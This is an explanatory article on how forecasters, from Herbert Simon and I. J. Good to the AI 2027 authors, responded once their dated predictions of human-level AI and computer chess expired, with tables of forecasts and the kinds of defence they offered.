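# What forecasters did when their dated predictions of transformative technology expired

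## What is a dated forecast, and when has one failed?

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), by the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Simon had given the paper as a lecture in November 1957, so the prediction expired in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

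A dated forecast is a public statement that a named technology will, or will not, exist by a stated time. Since the 1950s, researchers, engineers, company heads and futurists have made many such forecasts about thinking machines, fusion power, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and cars that drive themselves. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which concerned when machines would match human thinking. Many such dates have now passed. A forecast expires when its stated time passes, whether or not the prediction came true. Judging whether it failed requires finding out exactly what the forecaster named and how sure the forecaster was, and some of the statements turn out not to have been forecasts at all.

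### Milestones and the rules for judging them

A forecast's milestone is the event being predicted. People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, use quite different milestones. For the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave dates for the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the community's 2026 forecast for the first "general AI system" centred on November 2030, and its forecast for a "weakly general" one on September 2027. The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test (holding a typed conversation that a judge takes for a person's), do well on the mathematics section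 of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game, among other things. These forecasts span twenty years partly because different people, forecasting in different years, disagreed, and partly because they were dating different events.

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that a judge uses to decide whether the milestone was reached. In Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the company asks for criteria that leave little room for discretion, deal with edge cases and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. Its administrators judge the outcome, and the person who wrote the question may not. Metaculus also asks writers to check whether a clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. It lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?"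 as a question that struggles to pass this test, because it leaves open how to tell one type of AI goal from another.

Forecasters who don't define their terms in advance tend to discover the ambiguity at the deadline. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling something, or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list message from the October after Deep Blue's win, Crocker (1997) argued that the machine was not yet world champion, because its makers had built it specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have gone out in the preliminary rounds of the championship. He had a point, since the original wording, reprinted in Conversable Economist's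 *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was "the world's chess champion". The dispute affects only the date of arrival, because the forecast missed its ten-year deadline on either reading.

Vagueness about likelihood does as much damage as vagueness about the event. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most respondents put the probability of a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and 80%. A pundit who says something "may" happen can claim credit if it does, and has said nothing false if it does not.

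Most older forecasts came without criteria for judging them, so a later judge has to reconstruct the claim from the text. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend looking for the most reasonable version of the claim that events could prove false. They borrow a warning from Schopenhauer's manual of debating tricks, whose first tricks are to exaggerate an opponent's claim and to narrow one's own. Critics of a failed forecast have a motive to exaggerate what it claimed, while its author has a motive to narrow it.

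### Several meanings of one date

If a forecaster gives only a single year, or point date, readers have to guess what it means. It may be the modal year, which the forecaster thinks most likely, or the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A full probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every year, provides both. The table shows an invented distribution for the arrival of AGI, as someone might have written it at the start of 2026.

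| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 11% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year is 2027. The 17% for 2031 to 2035 is spread over five years, or about 3.4% each. Yet this forecaster sees a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027, and the median date is the end of 2029. The most likely year is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed toward later dates, since AGI cannot arrive before the present but can arrive very late or never.

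Few people will fill in a whole table, so surveys often ask for only a few points on it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025) reports a survey of this kind that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. For the 50% year, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The answers were lopsided in the same way, since respondents could enter any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

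Newspapers have confused the modal year with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI passes the human level in 2027. Scott Alexander explained the choice of year in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that launched the scenario. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because, Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave much the same account in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

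The team later released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers wrote that the group had pushed its date back. The Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old modal year with a figure from the new model that was closer to a median, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The invented figures in the table show how misleading this can be. If that forecaster's median moved from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030, the change would be one year, but a reporter who started from 2027 would count three. The group accepted some of the blame because it had given its old medians little prominence.

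### Why a date can pass without a failure

If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 30% chance of happening by some year, and is well calibrated, about seven of them will fail to happen by then. FiveThirtyEight (2023), a news site known for its election forecasts, said it checked its calibration by seeing whether events it had put at 30 percent "actually happened about 30 percent of the time". Most people do badly on such checks without practice. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that they are typically overconfident, with statements made at 90% confidence proving true perhaps 70% of the time.

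Three of the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave median years of 2020, 2022 and 2023 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. All three years passed without it, but a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance of that outcome. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that a very demanding milestone of their own would be reached by 2027. If it isn't, the outcome they thought 90% likely will have happened, though they will still need to revise their forecast to exclude the years that have passed.

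Giving a probability protects a forecaster only up to a point. If one event given a 30% chance fails to happen, that is weak evidence against the forecaster. If ten unrelated events were each given a 30% chance and none happened, the evidence is much stronger, because the chance of that would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or a little under 3%, if those probabilities were right. This calculation works only for unrelated events, so it doesn't apply to hundreds of survey respondents who all gave 10% by 2022, since a single fact settled all their forecasts. One miss at 95% is much stronger evidence against a forecaster than one miss at 30%. In ordinary speech, "will" without a number is much nearer to 95% than to 30%, so a reader can fairly hold the speaker to it.

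Forecasts of "not before" or "never" can also fail, if the technology arrives early. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, an airliner that held ten people. In a milder case, Kokotajlo expected in 2021 that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Astral Codex Ten notes that it did so in late 2022. A forecast of "not before 2030" can fail on any day before 2030, whereas "by 2030" can fail only at the deadline. An early miss is easy to overlook because it can come in a year when nobody has a reason to check.

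### Forecasts, schedules, targets and sales promises

Some dated statements were goals rather than predictions of what would probably happen. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of OTexts' online statistics textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible using all the information available. Goals are what someone would like to happen, and planning is working out what actions would make the forecast match the goal. According to the chapter, organisations too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. A target date is a goal in this sense, so missing it does not necessarily mean that anyone held a false belief.

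A project schedule is closer to a forecast. It lists what a team will finish by when, provided that the team gets the money, staff and parts it needs. Armstrong and colleagues treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will succeed if somebody carries it out. A judge can score such a prediction only if the condition was met. If the money never came, the schedule was never tested, so it can't be counted as correct.

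OpenAI gave a clear example of a target in autumn 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. He warned that the company might fail completely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reported that the company had reached the goal by its own measurements. The same paragraph defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI set the target, defined the intern and measured the result, and Metaculus would not let a question's writer settle it this way.

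Sales promises are harder to classify. When a company head tells customers that a product will arrive next year, the statement is public and dated, and customers may pay because of it, so it seems fair to score it as a forecast. But it is poor evidence of what the company's engineers believed, and anyone who uses it to measure experts' judgement should mention who was selling what.

### What forecasters do when the date passes

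Once a date has expired, the forecaster's response usually takes one of eight forms, or some mixture of them.

| Response | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Score the miss and concede | The forecaster repeats the original claim and calls it wrong. |
| Move the date | The milestone stays the same and a new date replaces the old one. |
| Reinterpret the claim | The forecast comes out right, or nearly right, only on a meaning that its wording did not plainly have. |
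| Cite an unmet condition | The forecaster points to something the forecast assumed, usually funding, that nobody supplied. |
| Disown the forecast | The forecaster admits the words but says that they were never a serious view, or are one no longer. |
| Deny having made it | The forecaster says that he or she never made the claim. |
| Say nothing | The forecaster goes on writing about the subject and never mentions the old date. |
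| Reaffirm it | The forecaster knows that the date has passed and stands by the forecast anyway. |

Forecasters often respond in more than one way. In 2022, Lifland conceded that he had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two standard tests, and he also brought his median for AGI forward from 2060 to about 2050. Forecasters who use the off-on-timing defence say they were right in substance and wrong only about the date. They concede less than they seem to, because if the claim was "within ten years", the ten years were part of the substance.

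Several of the eight can be legitimate, depending on what the forecaster originally said. Forecasters should move a date as evidence comes in, provided that they keep the old date visible. Silence may mean only that nobody asked. Disowning a forecast is fair if the forecaster withdrew it before the deadline. Simon reaffirmed his predictions in his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), writing that he would make them again in the equivalent position. That can reasonably defend the reasoning behind a forecast, but the forecast still failed.

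A forecaster's denial of having predicted a date should be judged by documents from the time of the forecast. When headlines treated 2027 as a failed prediction, the AI Futures Project replied that its members had never been confident of that year. Alexander's launch post strongly supports this reply, because he gave medians later than 2027 when the scenario was published. The note about modal years on the scenario's web page is weak support, because it was added in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

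The unmet-condition defence needs the same kind of proof. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a catastrophic war would excuse those forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) announced that AI Futures forecasts would from then on assume AI development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. It admitted that the supplementary materials had implied something else, and said that AI Futures had edited them. If governments do slow AI down, AI Futures can fairly cite this condition for forecasts made after the announcement. The defence would be much weaker for earlier forecasts, and a critic might need an archived copy of the original materials to show why.

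The same update shows how close an honest concession can come to reinterpretation. The authors graded their scenario and estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Their biggest error was in forecasting a survey measure of how much AI is on the public's mind. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but they still counted the forecast as a miss.

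## What did the founders of AI say once their dates had passed?

Simon and Newell's chess prediction was one of four in the same lecture. Simon gave each a ten-year limit, so all four expired in November 1967. When Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, asked him about AI researchers' rosy predictions, Simon replied "Starting with mine" and said that all but the chess prediction had come true on time, though he described the four more loosely than the published text did.

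| Subject | Published wording, 1958 | Simon's version, 1994 | When it came true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | A computer will be world champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | A computer will be world champion | 1997 |
| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer will prove "a significant mathematical theorem" | 1996 at the earliest, May 2026 at the latest |
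| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" | A computer will compose music "of aesthetic interest" | No clear date |
| Psychology | Most theories will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | Most theories will take the form of programs | Not by 1967, and arguably never |

### Scoring the four predictions

Simon did not name any theorem that a computer had proved by 1967. His and Newell's own program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems in logic, but Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published those theorems decades earlier. In a mailing-list message of October 1997, Gregory Sullivan suggested a 1996 proof by reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory, which showed that all "Robbins algebras" are Boolean. Mathematicians had been trying to settle that question since the 1930s. Sullivan conceded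 that the program had proved the theorem without discovering it, since Herbert Robbins had posed the problem. He also mentioned the four-colour map theorem, but people and computers had shared the work of proving it.

A better candidate arrived in May 2026, when The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Erdős had posed the problem in 1946, so the model did not choose its own question, but disproving his conjecture is much closer to discovering a theorem than confirming it would have been. If only this result counts, the prediction came true more than 58 years late.

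Simon's evidence for the music prediction was that he had played records of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without saying what they were, and they had told him they found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music", he told Stewart. But a few musicians are not "critics", and "interesting" is weaker than "considerable aesthetic value". A more serious problem is that Simon said in the 1957 lecture itself, which Conversable Economist reprints at length, that the Illinois computer was already composing music and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting. The 1994 version of the prediction was therefore true before he made it, so he can't have meant only that.

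By Simon's own testimony, his prediction that most theories in psychology would be written as computer programs failed. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how slowly psychologists took up the idea that a program could be a theory of thinking. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969, though its co-founder favoured the new approach. Its researchers had a computer, but in 1965–66 debugging and maintenance took 56 of the 83 hours that they used it in an average week. Simon found this account convincing. He added that when he and his colleagues tried to recruit younger psychologists at his university in the 1960s, most "did not become believers". To Stewart he said only that one could "quibble about the word most", but without that word there would have been little to predict. The idea of the mind as a computer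 did spread after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s, but accepting the idea fell far short of writing most theories as programs.

### How Simon defended the record

The New York Times printed a short interview with Simon beside Turkle's *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his autobiography. He said he still felt good about the chess prediction: "Only the time frame was a bit short." This off-on-timing defence preserves little of his prediction, since plenty of people in 1957 could have agreed that a machine would win some day.

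In 1994 Simon told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that it would take forty years, not ten, for a computer to become champion. Forty years from the lecture was 1997, so this second forecast was almost exactly right. Simon deserves some credit, although the forecast had become easier to make by then. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, but machines beat two respected grandmasters in the following years and made the goal look reachable.

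He also offered what he called an alibi, that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess and it never came. This is an unmet-condition defence. The chess prediction did contain a condition, but it was about the rules of competition. Simon and Newell based all four predictions on recent developments and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", and did not make them depend on a larger effort. More effort might not have been enough anyway. IBM started its chess project in late 1989 and won within eight years, which suggests that money mattered, but Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and nobody could have bought such a machine in 1967.

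When Deep Blue won, Simon did not revisit his forecast in the commentary he wrote with Toshinori Munakata for *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). They argued that chess knowledge explained most of the machine's improvement since Kasparov had beaten it the year before. IBM had doubled its speed, but this let it look ahead by only a fraction of one extra move. The machine had become better at recognising types of position and judging each type differently, which is closer to how Simon thought people play. In private he may have been less satisfied. Gobet, a former collaborator, recalled in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon* that Simon was pleased to see the forecast vindicated but disappointed that a program relying essentially on brute force had done it.

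In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Simon emailed him the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". By the published wording, none of the four had clearly come true by the deadline. Three of them count as correct only under the weaker versions of 1994, so Simon was reinterpreting his predictions as well as reaffirming them. He said he would have made them again "for the same reasons", but one of those reasons was the speed of research, and the forecasts he based on it were too early.

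Simon defended his prediction differently in conversation. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later studied at Simon's university, had laughed at it because he had read articles about the program behind it and knew how badly it played. In a recollection reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner wrote that whenever they discussed it, Simon said such predictions were important for science because they galvanised a field toward certain goals. They may do so, but that is a reason to set targets, and Simon had called his claims "predictions" in the lecture. His defence also gives a forecaster no reason to be accurate. The mathematician Richard Bellman had seen the incentive to be optimistic straight away. His 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered would-be prophets a mocking "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative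 predictions."

Newell's response is easier to find in his research than in any statement. *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, says that after the first burst of programs he became increasingly concerned with finding and overcoming the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. He spent more than thirty years on this.

### "Any work that a man can do"

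Simon made a broader forecast in 1960, that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often quote this sentence alone. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quoted the surrounding passage, in which Simon was predicting what jobs people would hold in 1980.

Simon based that prediction on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the tasks where its relative edge is greatest, even if one party is better at everything. Suppose a machine keeps accounts ten times as cheaply as a person and mends roofs twice as cheaply. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for accounts, and people will go on mending roofs. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work requiring flexible handling of rough surroundings,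 such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face service. He thought people would be only "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's day-to-day work.

Muehlhauser concluded that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI. The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting the end of human employment by 1980, and critics who suggest otherwise exaggerate his claim. But the context is a weaker defense of his technical claim, that machines would be able to do any work a person can. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so the passage is compatible with a literal reading of the famous sentence. No machine in 1980 came close to being able to do all the work a person could.

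Three years after that date, Simon told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. This version of the claim had no expiry date.

### I. J. Good's moving date

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave several dates for a machine that would take over scientific work from people. Muehlhauser traced them through four texts.

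| Text | Milestone | Date given | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, causing an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

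The 1959 range comes from Good's formula, "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". The milestones differ somewhat, but they follow the same idea. In the 1965 text, published as *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". In 1959 and 1962 he had already expected a good enough machine to design a better one and set off rapid progress. His cost estimate also rose. In 1959 he suggested $100 million for the first such machine, and his 1962 figure works out at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

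Good was more careful than his dates suggest. His 1959 estimate applied only if somebody built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on". If "odds on" meant 60%, and half of that chance fell before 1979, he was giving the machine only about a 30% chance of existing by then, so the miss does not count much against him. He also thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built by the end of the century, but that could mean as little as 51%, so this miss does not discredit him badly either.

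Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, a shift of sixteen years in eight. He made the change long before 1978 and gave a wide range, as an honest forecaster should. But in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with its dangers. The late end of his range, 2004, passed without the machine being built.

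### Minsky, Life magazine and "three to eight years"

The most extreme forecast of the period was attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, who may never have made it. On 20 November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky had told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would be a genius within months of learning to educate itself. The forecast expired in 1978 at the latest.

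Minsky denied having said it. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, two historians of AI whom Muehlhauser quotes, report that he protested in writing when the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said that the team was changing computers when Darrach visited and never demonstrated anything for him. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, but Crevier wrote that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

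The evidence on the other side is weaker but not negligible. Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, several of whom thought Minsky too hopeful and asked for fifteen years instead, but this too rests on Darrach's word. Minsky's written rebuttal would be the best evidence, but Muehlhauser did not know whether anyone still had a copy. Minsky's memory of his views in 1970 is also doubtful. He said in the 1997 interview that he had believed in "realism", as expressed by John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing the remark dates from 1981.

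A book that Minsky published in 1967 fits poorly with that memory. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Someone who thought the answer could take four hundred years would not have written this. The book doesn't prove that he said "three to eight years" to a journalist, and the article is too unreliable for that quotation to be scored as his forecast, so the 1967 passage is the one to score. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast expired between 1992 and 1997, when programs still could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects.

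Minsky had been more cautious in 1961, when he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". At a panel discussion that year, he offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

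McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that founded AI research, later made a forecast that was almost impossible to refute. In 1977 he said that progress would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". Only success before 1982 or failure until 2477 could prove him wrong. He did make clear, usefully, that the missing ingredient was ideas and that he could not predict when they would come. He had probably been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2006 McCarthy conceded that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

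### The Levy bet

McCarthy did make one forecast with fixed terms. In 1968, at a cocktail party during an AI workshop in Edinburgh, he lost a chess game to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, and said a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong. Levy was earning £895 a year, according to a later quotation from him in *The History of Computer Chess* (Ginger_GM). Donald Michie, the host, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California at Davis joined later, and the stake more than doubled.

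The bet was about a match, so one lost game would not settle it. For most of the decade, Levy thought the programs were too weak to be worth a serious challenge, but he changed his mind when Chess 4.5 began doing well. He played its successor, Chess 4.7, in Toronto in August and September 1978, in a match of up to six games. Levy drew the first game and won the next two. He lost the fourth after trying a risky opening he did not normally play, then won the fifth and the match.

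So many people asked Levy whether he had got his money that he answered in a computer chess newsletter in February 1979. In his letter, reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, he wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert "all paid promptly and with good sportsmanship". Kozdrowicki had not paid, and had refused to respond positively to several calls and letters. By Levy's account, three of the four losers conceded without arguing about what the forecast had meant. A forecaster with looser terms could have defended the prediction by pointing out that Chess 4.7 had won a game against an international master.

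McCarthy's forecast came true in 1989, when a program called Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0. It had taken 21 years instead of ten.

Some of Levy's other forecasts did worse than his bet. In 1973 he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn the title of international master before the end of the century, and wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979, after winning a hard match, he was sure that a computer would in due course be a "terrifyingly good" world champion, according to an interview partly reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He also bet a Soviet programmer, Vladimir Arlazarov, a case of Scotch in 1977 that a computer could not master a particular endgame, and lost about a year later.

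Kasparov also underestimated how quickly computer chess would improve. Scientific American (1990) reported that when he was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Some optimists about computer chess were off by decades, but sceptics who thought their predictions were safe could be wrong within a year.

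The early researchers had cared about chess because they thought it would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, but Deep Blue's victory did not reveal them. McCarthy's review in Science the following month, *AI as Sport* (1997), described the victory as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". In a passage quoted by HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010), he complained that competition and commerce had displaced science in computer chess, and compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

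### Why researchers stopped giving dates

Not everyone shared the founders' optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism at length two years later. In 1973 Michie, one of the losers of the Levy bet, published the first known survey on the question, in which 67 British and American computer scientists were asked in 1972 when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% chose between twenty and fifty years, and 42% chose more than fifty. The first group's predictions had failed by 1992, and the second group's dates had passed by 2022 without a machine that most researchers would have described as having adult human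 intelligence. The third and largest group was nearest the truth, but its answer was also the least specific, since it set no latest date.

By then many researchers had grown wary. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory seemed to be in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. A few years later, as a graduate student there, he found that methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Researchers turned from general problem solvers to "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. They also mostly stopped publishing dates for human-level AI. One collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating the growth of computing power.

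This silence is ambiguous. Muehlhauser thinks the field had learned from its mistakes, and Crevier described older researchers warning younger ones against overclaiming. But a researcher who gives no date also cannot be wrong about it, and outsiders learn less from no date than from a wide range of years with probabilities attached.

When expert systems became profitable in the early 1980s, AI veterans worried about another round of inflated expectations. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that the field was "being whipsawed by our history". Researchers had exaggerated when money was short, he said, and a new fad might now raise hopes that they could not satisfy. In 1984 a panel of senior scientists discussed the danger in public. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years, and urged his colleagues to discipline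 themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", a term that dates from this discussion. The panel is a rare case of a research community citing its own failed predictions while business was good, though it warned about expectations in general and did not score anyone's forecast. The boom continued despite the warning, and spending on the AI industry went from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

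The decade's most prominent deadline came from Japan, which in 1981 announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In June 1992, Andrew Pollack wrote in The New York Times that the project had cost more than $400 million, had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, replied that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start, which made the outcome look worse than it was. He had some grounds for saying so, because people abroad who wanted research money had good reason to make the project sound formidable. American companies had formed a research consortium in response to the Japanese plan, and Britain had restored research funding that it had cut in the 1970s.

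## What did the authors of singularity dates do?

Most AI researchers had stopped publishing dates for human-level machines by the 1980s, but a few writers still gave them, and several dated an event they called the singularity. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it approaches infinity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). These writers expected technological progress to behave like that once technology had produced minds more intelligent than people's. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared this change to the rise of human life on Earth.

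### Moravec's changing arithmetic

Hans Moravec studied under John McCarthy, who thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only ideas were missing. Moravec came to the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. He therefore dated human-level machines by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists his successive estimates.

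| Time of estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories received | About twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
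| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The last two estimates start from the retina, whose function is well understood. Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one such feature, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina makes these detections about ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

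In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had used the same billion for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which made the brain equal to only 10,000 retinas. He later scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This was the only step that changed, and it multiplied the requirement by ten. He also wanted a machine that cost a tenth as much, so he needed a hundred times as much computing per dollar. The date hardly moved, because data from the 1990s showed that the cost of computing was falling faster than he had assumed. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) put the arrival of these machines in the 2020s.

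Moravec's dates of 2010 and 2040 are for different milestones, although they are sometimes treated as a single date that slipped. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), for example, has an imaginary Moravec announce strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to have the brain's power before 2010. In his later book, *Robot*, he expected robots with human-level reasoning by about 2040, some ten years after the cheap hardware. Most of the thirty-year difference therefore comes from the change of milestone, and little of it from his new estimate of the brain's power.

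The supercomputer forecast came true early. By 2004, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. But nobody had a machine close to human level. Moravec noted that robotics researchers had no access to such computers, which he could offer as a defence. He could also blame a lack of funding for the failure of his earliest dates, since he had assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme and saw by the end of the 1970s that none was coming. This defence is better than Simon's appeal to an unmet condition, because by Moravec's account the condition was part of the original calculation. He also published the sequence of dates himself, though his account leaves out 2010 and 2040.

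### What Vinge's window committed him to

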